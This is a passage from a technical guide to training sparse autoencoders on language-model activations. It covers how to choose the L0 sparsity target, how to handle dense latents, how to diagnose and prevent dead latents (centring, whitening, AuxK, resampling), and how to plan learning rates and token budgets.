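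| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | 500 million | Long shallow region, with the steep rise starting below about 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 1 billion | Minimum around 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 1 billion | Minimum around 250 to 300 |

In each case, probing worked best near the L0 just above the steep rise. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimated the correct L0 at about 200 to 250, while most of the open-source SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. They also suspect, but did not test, that mixed latents explain some of the disappointing results from steering, where researchers push a model's activations along a latent's direction to change its output.

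The probing results support an L0 of around 200 for probing on these layers, but they are weaker evidence that 200 is the true number of features. An SAE with a low L0 also discards information, which could hurt a classifier even if every latent represented a single feature. The differences are also modest, with layer 12 F1 scores between roughly 0.78 and 0.84.

There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, the projections of activations onto the decoder directions suggested that some latents had become purer while others had become more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that the same average can be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why its probing scores held up much better than BatchTopK's at high L0. Real activations may also contain features that are not single directions, or components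 closer to noise, which would make the true L0 less well defined than in the synthetic data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low, and advise using it with a downstream test where one exists. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$. This worked well on synthetic data but needed too much tuning on language models to be very useful.

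### What other measurements show

Gao and colleagues also found that probe scores based on single latents improved as $k$ increased and then declined. But explanations of latents as simple token patterns became less accurate at higher $k$. McDougall and colleagues found little loss of interpretability at higher L0 in Gemma Scope 2, where a language model wrote the explanations. The two interpretability results are compatible if latents in denser SAEs respond to properties that a sentence can describe but a token pattern can't, although neither group established that this is the reason.

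Another test uses words with more than one meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest. The test is whether the same latent is the most active on the shared word in both sentences. A good SAE should have the same top latent if the meanings match and different ones if they don't.

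On GPT-2 small, ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. This is the reverse of the order expected from the trade-off curves, and Minegishi and colleagues conclude that an SAE with a better curve does not necessarily separate meanings better. Their wider SAEs also scored higher, but accuracy levelled off when there were about 64 times as many latents as dimensions.

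The ranking of methods is hard to interpret because the TopK SAEs had 96, 192 or 384 active latents for activations with only 768 dimensions, and the comparison doesn't match L0 across methods. The F1 score also favors SAEs whose most active latent rarely changes. An SAE with one latent that was always the most active would get every same-meaning pair right and every different-meaning pair wrong, for an F1 score of 0.67, while random guessing would score about 0.5. Minegishi and colleagues recommend looking at all their metrics together, and acknowledge that the most active latent may be unrelated to the word's meaning. Their test supports checking word senses separately from the curve, but it doesn't identify the best L0.

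### Latents that are active on many tokens

A few latents can use up much of the L0 budget. Forty latents that are each active on 30% of tokens contribute 12 to the mean L0, which leaves 38 of a target of 50 for all the other latents. McDougall and colleagues use a penalty to remove such latents.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue against removing dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the activations, and trained new SAEs on the result. The new SAEs learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of sparser latents, the new SAEs still learned dense ones. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

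Dense latents therefore seem to come from particular directions in the residual stream rather than from a fault in training. This does not show that each latent matches one feature, because a different set of latents could cover the same directions.

Many latents that are active on a large share of tokens come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. If that quantity matters on every token, at least one latent in the pair will be active on a large share of tokens.

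Sun and colleagues linked some dense latents to specific functions. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context, which is relevant to almost every prediction. Twenty-one dense latents in layer 25 raise or lower the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter. One pair of dense latents correlates strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair's direction changed that uncertainty.

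In the middle layers, some pairs seem to track whichever topics are current in a text. Steering along these pairs moved the model's continuation towards a topic the latent had been tracking in that text. For the pairs that steered best, a language model judge gave an uncertain verdict in 2% to 5% of cases with examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% with examples from other texts. A latent like this would do badly in a standard interpretability test, which checks for one meaning across all texts, even if the model uses the latent consistently.

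Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some of the others are noisy combinations of sparse features. But a penalty on all dense latents would also remove the useful ones. The SAE would then have to leave out their contribution or spread it over other latents, which could cause the same kind of mixing as a low L0. A safer default is to keep dense latents, list them separately, and hide them when they make the sparser ones harder to read.

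Dense latents also affect the choice of target L0. The 21 letter latents are a fifth of the dense latents in that layer 25 SAE. The full set of about 105 dense latents accounts for more than 10 active latents on an average token. Sun and colleagues found more dense latents in the last two layers than in the middle of the model, so the same L0 leaves fewer active latents for sparse features in those last layers.

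### A procedure for choosing L0

The numbers below are rules of thumb for a model of one to two billion parameters and an SAE with tens of thousands of latents.

1. **Choose a range from the use.** If people will read the active latents on each token, start with 25 to 100. For probing, steering or running the model on reconstructions, start with 100 to 400.
2. **Adjust it for the layer and width.** Go lower for a much narrower SAE, and allow for dense latents in the last layers. An SAE already trained on the same layer can show how much of the L0 they use.
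3. **Train two or three SAEs with L0 values a factor of two apart**, such as 50, 100 and 200. Otherwise train them alike, and give each run several hundred million tokens so that the decoder directions have time to settle.
4. **Compare $c_{\text{dec}}$ across the runs.** If it rises steeply from one L0 to the next lower one, rule out the lower value. If it is nearly flat, it can't decide between them.
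5. **Compare the runs on a task close to the intended use.** For a probe, allow the same number of latents in each run. Repeat the closest comparison with another seed.
6. **Choose the lowest L0 that avoids the steep rise and scores about as well as the best run.** If the highest L0 is clearly best, train one more SAE at twice that value before deciding. If the use requires an L0 below the steep rise, check important latents individually for mixed meanings.

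The target $k$ should stay fixed once the full run starts. If the run uses k-annealing, $k$ should decrease to the target without ever dropping below it.

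## Dead latents: causes, detection and prevention

An SAE can meet its target L0 on every token while most of its latents are never active. TopK with $k = 32$ keeps 32 latents per token, but they may always come from the same small part of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in an SAE for GPT-2 small trained without countermeasures. They also cite a 2024 Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. With countermeasures, 7% of the 16 million latents in their own largest SAE were dead.

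Dead latents still take up memory and compute, and they raise reconstruction error because they leave the SAE with fewer working latents. The formula that Gao's group fitted to GPT-4 SAEs gives a rough estimate of the increase. For an SAE with 131,072 latents at $k = 32$, losing 7% of the latents would raise the error by about 0.6%, losing 30% by about 3%, and losing 90% by about 24%. A few percent of dead latents therefore does little harm to reconstruction, although each could have represented a feature.

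### Why latents can be dead before training starts

It is natural to assume that latents die because something goes wrong in training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, started from that assumption and found that, in the worst cases, most latents are dead before the first update. In some layers, a few dimensions of the activation vector have nearly the same large value on every token, which gives the activations a large mean $\mu$. At initialisation the biases are zero and each encoder row $w_i$ points in a random direction, so the pre-activation of latent $i$ is

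$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first term, the shift, is the same for every token. Only the second term, the signal, depends on the text.

Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder weight of 0.01 on that coordinate adds 10 to a latent's pre-activation, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10. If the encoder row has length one, the combined contribution of the other coordinates has a standard deviation of only about 1. The latent with the positive weight is therefore active on practically every token, and the latent with the negative weight is never active.

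Simon and colleagues measure the size of the problem with

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of each dimension's standard deviation across tokens. With 768 dimensions, the example has a $\gamma$ of about 36.

A latent can start out dead in two ways. It is dead by ReLU if its shift is so negative that no token's signal raises its pre-activation above zero. It is dead by TopK if latents with larger shifts keep it out of the $k$ largest on every token.

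Both rates follow from $\gamma$ if the signal is roughly normal. Across random encoder rows, the shift has a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Across tokens, the signal has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and in a sample of $N$ tokens its largest value is about $C$ standard deviations, with $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A latent is dead by ReLU when its shift is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels $d$ and gives

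$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For TopK, a latent has to exceed a higher bar than zero. When $\gamma$ is large, almost the same $k$ latents have the largest pre-activations on every token, so the bar is roughly the $k$-th largest shift:

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

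For an SAE with $n = 8{,}192$, $k = 64$ and $\gamma = 8$, and a sample of 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26 and $C/\gamma$ is 0.53. With ReLU, $\Phi(-0.53)$ gives about 30% of latents dead because they are never positive. With TopK, $t_k$ is 2.42 and $\Phi(1.89)$ gives 97% dead. That 97% includes the 30%, because a latent that is never positive never ranks among the top $k$. The other 67% are positive on some tokens but never among the top $k$, which leaves only about 240 of the 8,192 latents alive.

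| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK, including dead by ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |

These values use the same $n$, $k$ and $C$. As $\gamma$ grows, the TopK rate approaches $1 - k/n$ and the ReLU rate approaches 50%, since half of all random directions point away from the mean. The TopK formula fits closely only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, because below that the top $k$ latents change more from token to token.

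### How well the prediction holds, and for which models

Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on untrained SAEs for 454 model-layer combinations from 19 language, image, protein and genome models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the dead fraction was 0.82 for deaths by ReLU and 0.89 for deaths by TopK. This means $\gamma$ puts layers in nearly the right order, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted percentages are right. On some layers of two protein models, the formula predicted too many deaths by ReLU, because real activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which lift some latents above zero.

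After training, dead latents were most common in SAEs for protein and vision models. For many of these models, even the best configuration left most latents dead. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, but they used middle layers of small models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. Only 87 of the 454 layers came from language models.

SAEs trained on larger language models can have many dead latents. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents for 50 million tokens without AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead latents. Between 61% and 83% of latents were dead at three layers of Qwen3-8B, and between 54% and 69% at three layers of Gemma 2 2B. In the paper's main runs, which used AuxK, the dead fraction was about zero. Fifty million tokens is a short run, and some of the dead latents might have revived with more training. Still,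 the results are a good reason not to assume that SAEs trained on language models can do without countermeasures.

### Recovering or stuck

Training can revive latents that start out dead. A dead latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can revive only through changes elsewhere in the SAE. The two kinds of dead latents revive at very different speeds.

Latents that are dead because TopK excludes them revive quickly. At first, the latents that point along the mean activation are active on every token, and they learn to reconstruct that mean. Their activations then shrink, so other latents need a smaller activation to enter the top $k$. In Simon and colleagues' experiments on synthetic activations with a $\gamma$ of 20, this took about 200,000 steps, or 820 million vectors at their batch size of 4,096.

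Latents killed by the ReLU revive only as $b_{\text{pre}}$, the offset that the SAE subtracts before encoding, approaches the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze this bias, those latents never revived. When they trained it, the bias covered 99% of the distance to the mean within about 200,000 steps if $\gamma$ was 5 or less. After 2 million steps, it had covered only 90% at a $\gamma$ of about 20, and 50% to 70% at 30 and above, where 75% to 90% of latents were still dead.

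The bias is slow partly because the inputs multiply the encoder weights but not the bias. When the mean is large, a small change in the weights has a large effect, while the bias has to move the full distance to the mean. The live latents therefore learn the mean first and remove most of the error that would have moved the bias. Recovery also depends on the absolute size of the mean. One layer of AlphaFold3 and one of the protein model ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times as long. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3 and 83% for ESM3.

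The 200,000-step figure comes from a toy SAE with 100 latents, and the timing changes with the learning rate, so it is not a deadline for a language model SAE. It does show that a high dead fraction early in a run may be temporary, since a billion tokens at 4,096 per step is only about 244,000 steps.

The total dead count can also be flat while many latents change state. As the live latents' activations shrink, some fall below zero and become dead by ReLU. At a $\gamma$ of 20, these new deaths offset about half of the TopK revivals, and at 30 they offset nearly all of them. Three measurements on a fixed sample help distinguish a run that is recovering from one that is stuck:

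| Measurement | Recovering | Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Dead fraction each time the token count doubles | Falls clearly | Hardly changes |
| Largest pre-activation of each dead latent | Mostly positive, or rising towards zero | Mostly negative and not rising |
| Share of the mean in the bias, $b_{\text{pre}} \cdot \mu / \lVert\mu\rVert^2$ | Near 1, or rising steadily | Well below 1 and barely moving |

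If the dead latents have positive pre-activations but their number does not fall, the mean is probably not the cause, and the sparsity settings or the rank of the activations are more likely causes.

With AuxK or a matched initialisation of encoder and decoder, Gao and colleagues saw the dead count spike early and then generally decline. Part of such a spike may come from the counting window filling up. How fast the count declines depends on width and sparsity. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained TopK SAEs with AuxK on GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, using 2,048 to 16,384 latents and values of $k$ from 16 to 256. Wider and sparser SAEs took longer to reach 90% live latents, and some never did, so a pilot at $k = 128$ is a poor guide to how soon a run at $k = 32$ should recover.

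### Deaths that training causes

Latents that are active at initialisation can also die during training, usually because the sparsity pressure is too high. Simon and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on an image model. The SAE had no dead latents at initialisation, but about 80% died at the highest L1 coefficient they tried. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that the first few SAEs trained on a one-layer language model lost almost all their latents because the L1 penalty was too high. Lowering $k$ during training can also kill latents.

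A high learning rate can kill latents too, because a large update may push a latent's pre-activations below zero on every token. The size of this effect is unclear. Simon and colleagues write that the learning rate alone can raise the dead fraction from near zero to over 90% on synthetic data, even with a correction for the mean. But according to the caption of the figure they cite, the dead fraction stays below 6% at all learning rates with the correction. Gao and colleagues noticed that lowering the learning rate late in some runs reduced the number of dead latents, though they call this anecdotal.

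The Adam optimiser is another possible cause. It scales each update using running averages of past gradients, and these go out of date while a latent is inactive. When the latent next activates, Adam may make a disproportionately large update that switches it off again. SparseAdam avoids this by updating the averages only for latents with a nonzero gradient. Simon and colleagues did not test SparseAdam, but they cite earlier work in which it substantially reduced the number of dead latents.

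Some latents become extremely rare without dying. The replication post found no dead latents in its main SAE, but about 60% were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing them lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. A commenter suggested that these latents were still dying, but more and more slowly, because a latent's weights change only when it is active. But their frequencies drifted upwards late in training, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The run also reinitialised the rarest latents every 120 million tokens, so it was not a clean test of the idea. A better test would be to exempt a random subset of rare latents from reinitialisation and see whether their frequencies keep falling.

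A low dead count can therefore hide a large group of latents that contribute almost nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests counting latents as dead if they are active on fewer than 0.01% of tokens, with the threshold adjusted to the setting. In an SAE with 16 million latents and an L0 of 32, a fixed cutoff of 0.01% would count nearly all of them as dead. A cutoff relative to the average frequency, such as one hundredth of L0 divided by $n$, works better across SAE widths. It can also flag rare but useful latents, so inspecting a few before removing any is worthwhile.

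### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Extra cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed encoder initialisation | Starts each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction | None | Leaves the shift from the mean |
| Bias at the activation centre | Removes the shift before training | One small sample | Leaves deaths from low-rank activations |
| Whitening | Gives all directions equal variance | A covariance estimate | Changes which errors count most |
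| AuxK | Trains dead latents on the remaining error | About 10% more compute | Gives no gradient to latents that are never positive |
| Resampling | Resets dead latents towards poorly reconstructed activations | Little compute, several settings | Disturbs training each time |
| Aligned training | Fixes the dot product of encoder and decoder directions at one | Almost none | Tests cover only two small language models |

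Transposed initialisation starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, then trains the two separately. Adding a latent with activation $z$ and unit decoder direction $v$ changes the squared error by $z^2 - 2z(v \cdot r)$, where $r$ is the part of the input not yet reconstructed. At the start of training, $r$ is nearly the whole input. If the encoder row equals $v$, then $z$ is about $v \cdot r$, and the latent lowers the error by about $z^2$. If the decoder direction is unrelated to the encoder row, $v \cdot r$ averages zero and the latent raises the error by $z^2$ on average, so gradient descent pushes its activation down. Gao and colleagues attribute most of their reduction in dead latents to this initialisation together with AuxK.

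**Centring the inputs.** Setting $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the centre of the activations removes the shift from every pre-activation before training starts. Simon and colleagues found that this cut the initial dead fraction from 83% to near zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. At a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without centring, and about 25% with AuxK. Centring kept the fraction near zero throughout training. The extra live latents were useful, as a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192. Centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, but it adds no computation during training.

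The choice of centre matters when a few extremely long activations pull the mean away from typical ones. At one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring, and 89% were dead when the activations were centred on the mean. None were dead with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled activations. Gao and colleagues also initialise the bias at the geometric median. Simon and colleagues compute this median from only 500 tokens.

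**Whitening.** Centring is not enough when nearly all the variance lies along a few directions. Latents that happen to point along those directions then have the largest pre-activations on every token, and the rest are dead by TopK. Simon and colleagues detect this with the effective rank of the activations,

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along principal component $i$. Four equal components give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

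Whitening rotates the activations onto their principal components and scales each to unit variance. It reduced the initial fraction of dead latents to zero in every model that Simon and colleagues tested, including a genomic model in which centring had left 73% dead. They recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. Their results suggest treating a rank that low as a reason to check whether whitening is needed, because centring alone was enough for three of the eight layers below that level. Centring was also enough for every layer above it, including all the language model layers, where the effective rank was at least 20% of the number of dimensions.

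Whitening also makes an error in a low-variance direction count as much as an equal relative error in a high-variance one. Delisle and Tan's rescaled SAE had this trade-off. Active Subspace Initialization instead starts the latents in high-variance directions without transforming the data, but it helped little in the most extreme layers.

**AuxK.** This loss trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In Gao and colleagues' version, the full loss is

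$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{aux}}.$$

The vector $z_{\text{aux}}$ contains the activations of the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations, and zeros elsewhere. Typically, $\alpha = 1/32$ and $k_{\text{aux}}$ is about half the residual stream's dimension. Gao et al. normalise the auxiliary error for each token, because its scale changes during training, and set the term to zero when it is occasionally undefined.

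*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) treats $e$ as a fixed target so that the auxiliary loss can't change the main reconstruction through the live latents. At its recorded checkpoints, at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead. The auxiliary reconstruction should leave out $b_{\text{pre}}$, because $\hat{x}$ already includes it. MacMillan and Ouellette's formula adds the bias a second time, which may have contributed to their slow recoveries if their code did the same.

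AuxK works less well when the mean is large. Simon and colleagues apply ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations, so a latent that is never positive gets no gradient from the extra loss. They found that AuxK mainly stops latents from dying through ReLU during training and doesn't make the bias learn faster. AuxK made a large difference at a $\gamma$ of 10 to 20 but little at 30 or more. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, also found that dead latents increased in BatchTopK SAEs at a very low L0 of 15, despite an auxiliary loss. Many of those latents were still active occasionally, which the paper interprets as a sign of poor local minima.

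JumpReLU SAEs can do without such a loss. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope relied on matched initialisation, decoder normalisation and warm-ups of the learning rate and the sparsity penalty.

**Resampling.** Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents towards inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives a simple version:

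1. List the latents that were inactive throughout the counting window.
2. Draw one random activation for each and compute its residual $x - \hat{x}$.
3. Scale the residual to length one and use it as the latent's decoder direction.
4. Set the encoder row to 0.1 times that direction and the encoder bias to zero.

Resetting Adam's running averages for these latents also helps, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* does. With TopK, the factor of 0.1 may keep a reset latent out of the top $k$, so it is worth checking at the next count whether the reset latents have become active.

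*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) resamples every dead latent using the activation with the largest residual in the batch. This is reasonable for its architecture because each latent can use only its own subset of the input dimensions, but in an ordinary SAE it would create identical latents. The method also turns resampling off when more than 80% of latents are dead, at which point a reset would replace most of the dictionary at once. Resampling interrupts the error curve, so convergence can be judged only well after the last round.

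**Aligned training.** Brzozowski and Chung enforce their constraint, a dot product of one between each latent's encoder and decoder directions, by learning a free vector $a_i$ for each latent and computing the encoder row from it:

$$w_i^{\text{enc}} = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot w_i^{\text{dec}}}{\lVert w_i^{\text{dec}}\rVert^2}\, w_i^{\text{dec}}.$$

The idea comes from a case with one latent, one activation vector and no biases, where perfect reconstruction requires this dot product to be exactly one. In ordinary SAEs, many latents have a value near one, but a second group has values near zero. Brzozowski and Chung regard the latents in this second group as artefacts of training.

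The constraint also reduced dead latents to near zero in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and in longer runs of 500 million tokens. However, an encoder row can still point away from the mean, so the constraint does not replace centring.

For a new TopK or BatchTopK run, transposed initialisation, centring and AuxK are the best default. They add little compute and address different causes, and there is evidence from the largest SAEs that AuxK works. Aligned training is a promising addition, but it has had much less independent testing.

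### From one batch to a decision to restart

The cutoffs in steps 4 to 6 are rules of thumb, apart from the 2% for effective rank.

1. Collect about 50,000 activations with the same mask and scaling as the training run. Use at least ten times as many activations as dimensions, because a small sample underestimates the effective rank.
2. Normalise a copy of each activation to zero mean and fixed length across its own entries, then compute $\gamma$ and the effective rank. Raw activations can hide the problem: normalising them raised $\gamma$ by a median factor of 2.5 across GPT-2's layers.
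3. Set $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the geometric median of the activations as the SAE will receive them. Do this whatever $\gamma$ is, and check that the training library does not reset the bias to zero. Above a $\gamma$ of about 3, that mistake would leave most latents dead at the start.
4. Run 100,000 tokens through the untrained SAE and count the latents that are never active. A very wide SAE needs more tokens, enough for the average latent to be active at least 25 times. If more than 5% are dead and the effective rank is below 2% of the dimensions, try whitening. If the rank is higher, look first for a mistake in the centring.
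5. Start training and set an alarm for a dead fraction above 10% after the first fifth of the token budget, or for a rise of five percentage points at any later time. For an SAE with about 16,000 latents and AuxK, 1% is a more useful level, since such a run should have almost none.
6. If the alarm goes off, use the three measurements above to decide whether the run is recovering. A fall from 40% to 20% between 100 and 200 million tokens would, at the same rate per doubling, leave about 5% dead at 800 million. Continue if the projected fraction at the end of the run is acceptable.
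7. If most dead latents have negative pre-activations and the bias is far from the mean, restart with the correct bias. Changing it midway would shift the inputs of every live latent. If the dead latents are sometimes positive, turn on AuxK or raise $k_{\text{aux}}$, and restart only if the fraction is still flat after another 100 million tokens.
8. If the deaths began during training, go back to the last checkpoint before the rise. Lower the learning rate, or tighten the sparsity more slowly.

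A restart late in a run is rarely worthwhile for a small, stable dead fraction, because it adds so little to the error.

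## Planning the learning rate, batch size and number of tokens

Even if nearly all latents are alive, a run can end before their directions have converged. The number of tokens needed depends on the width of the SAE, the learning rate, how rare the features are, and whether the aim is the lowest error for a given compute budget or fully converged latents.

### The best error for the compute, or convergence

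Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways to plan a run, which target either L(C) or L(N). L(C) is the lowest error achievable with a compute budget C. To reach it, you choose the width and the number of tokens together and ignore convergence, as researchers usually do when they pretrain language models. L(N) is the error that an SAE with N latents reaches once more training would improve it by less than some small margin. It represents the best reconstruction the training method can achieve at that width.

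The case for L(N) is that people use an SAE's individual latents, which they read, probe and steer with. People use a language model for its predictions, so it doesn't matter to them whether individual weights would still change with more training. Suppose the same compute could train either 131,072 latents on 400 million tokens or 32,768 latents on 1.6 billion. The wider SAE might have lower error, but at the same L0 its average latent would be active on one-sixteenth as many tokens during training.

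Training to L(N) can take too much compute. Gao's group could not do it for their SAE with 16 million latents, and they suggest that the ideal training budget in practice is between L(C) and L(N).

The choice also affects the learning rate, because the best rate for L(N) is about a quarter of the best rate for L(C). A high rate lowers the error quickly at first, but its large updates later move the weights back and forth around a good solution. The best rate in a sweep of short pilot runs will therefore tend to be about four times too high for a run to convergence. It is safer to run each candidate rate to convergence at a small width, or at least to divide the best rate from a short sweep by four.

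### From a pilot to a wider SAE

Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for SAEs on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, where $n$ is the width. The largest learning rate that still converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For an SAE eight times as wide as the pilot, the factors are

$$8^{0.6} \approx 3.5, \qquad 8^{0.65} \approx 3.9, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.35.$$

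The plan below assumes that a pilot run converged after 500 million tokens and that both runs have an L0 of 50. It also assumes that the best learning rate falls with width in the same way as the largest workable learning rate.

| | Pilot | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Learning rate | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Tokens to convergence | 500 million | 1.7 to 1.9 billion |
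| Activations of the average latent | 1.5 million | 0.66 to 0.74 million |
| Compute for the SAE, relative to the pilot | 1 | 28 to 31 |

Compute grows faster than the token count because the encoder scores every latent on every token. These figures exclude the compute for the language model's forward pass, which grows only with the number of tokens.

The estimate is rough. Gao's group call their individual fits noisy, especially on GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse set of learning rates and the token budget depends on the rate. The fits also average over several values of $k$. The pilot should use the same layer as the full run, since SAEs on earlier layers of GPT-2 small needed noticeably more tokens. The best learning rate also varied between layers and sites, but only within a factor of two. It is sensible to set aside more tokens than the formula gives and save checkpoints, so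 the run can continue if it has not converged.

The exponent can't stay below 1 at every width. If the token budget is $T = c\,n^{a}$ and each token activates $k$ latents, the average latent is active on

$$\frac{kT}{n} = c\,k\,n^{a-1}$$

tokens during training. With $a = 0.6$, every eightfold increase in width cuts this number by more than half, and it approaches zero as the SAE gets wider. But a latent needs some minimum number of activations, $m$, to learn anything. The budget must therefore be at least $mn/k$, which grows in proportion to the width. Gao and colleagues note one slight complication, which is that their initialisation would already be optimal for an infinitely wide TopK SAE. They expect this to make little difference at realistic widths.

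The average latent is far from running short of training examples. Extending the example to 16.8 million latents with an exponent of 0.6 gives a budget of 32 billion tokens, and the average latent still activates about 95,000 times. Latents that are much rarer than average run short much sooner.

### How many examples a rare latent gets

A latent with firing frequency $p$ is active on about $pT$ of the $T$ training tokens.

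| Firing frequency | 5 million tokens | 50 million | 500 million | 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 5 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |

A simple model shows why five activations are too few. Each time the latent is active, it gets one noisy example of its feature's direction. The noise is whatever else the SAE failed to reconstruct on that token. If this noise is $s$ times as long as the feature's own contribution and points in unrelated directions on different tokens, the average of $m$ examples has a cosine similarity with the true direction of about

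$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/m}}.$$

With $s = 3$, this equals 0.60 after 5 examples, 0.92 after 50 and 0.99 after 500. A latent for a feature that appears once per million tokens would still be far from its final direction after 5 million tokens and close to it after 500 million. Real training is harder because the encoder also has to learn which tokens contain the feature. Activations also cluster, so 500 of them may come from only about 50 separate passages.

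The overall error is almost useless for judging whether rare latents have been learned. Ten thousand latents, each with a frequency of $10^{-6}$, contribute only 0.01 to L0, or 0.02% of all activations at an L0 of 50. The error curve could be flat while all of them were still changing. This may partly explain why Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction needed far less data than reproducible latents.

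In the largest run by Gao's group, useful latents appeared late. Probe scores for single latents began to improve only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training.

You can turn this into a minimum token budget by choosing the rarest feature that matters and how many times it should activate during training. For a feature with a frequency of $10^{-7}$ to activate 500 times, you need 5 billion tokens, even if you expect from the pilot that the overall error will converge after 2 billion. If the rare features belong to a known subject, adding more text on that subject may take less compute than training for longer. A feature that activates on one in 10 million tokens of general web text might be 100 times as common in chemistry papers. But changing the mixture also changes which other features the SAE learns well.

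### What real projects have used

Published token budgets differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The smallest recent budgets come from research papers that train many SAEs to test a method. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), for example, uses 7,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 29 million tokens. Another common choice is 500 million tokens, which is the budget in the training configuration of SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also uses about 500 million tokens per run, and reports training 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in about 17 hours on two GPUs. In the table, dashes mark missing values.

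| Source | Year | Width | L0 | Batch size | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2023 | 0.5 to 8 times the input dimension | – | – | 5 to 50 million, one to three passes |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 2024 | 16 million | – | 131,072 in most runs | 40 billion, not to convergence |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 2024 | 16,384 | Several | 4,096 | 4 billion |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 2024 | 32,768 to 524,288 | Several | 4,096 | 8 billion |
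| Lieberum and colleagues | 2024 | 1,048,576 | Several | 4,096 | 16 billion |
| McDougall and colleagues | 2025 | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | 4,096 | – |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | 2025 | – | 50 to 820 | 2,048 | 500 million |
| *Size Doesn't Matter*, main runs | 2026 | 65,536 | 80 | 2,048 | 500 million |
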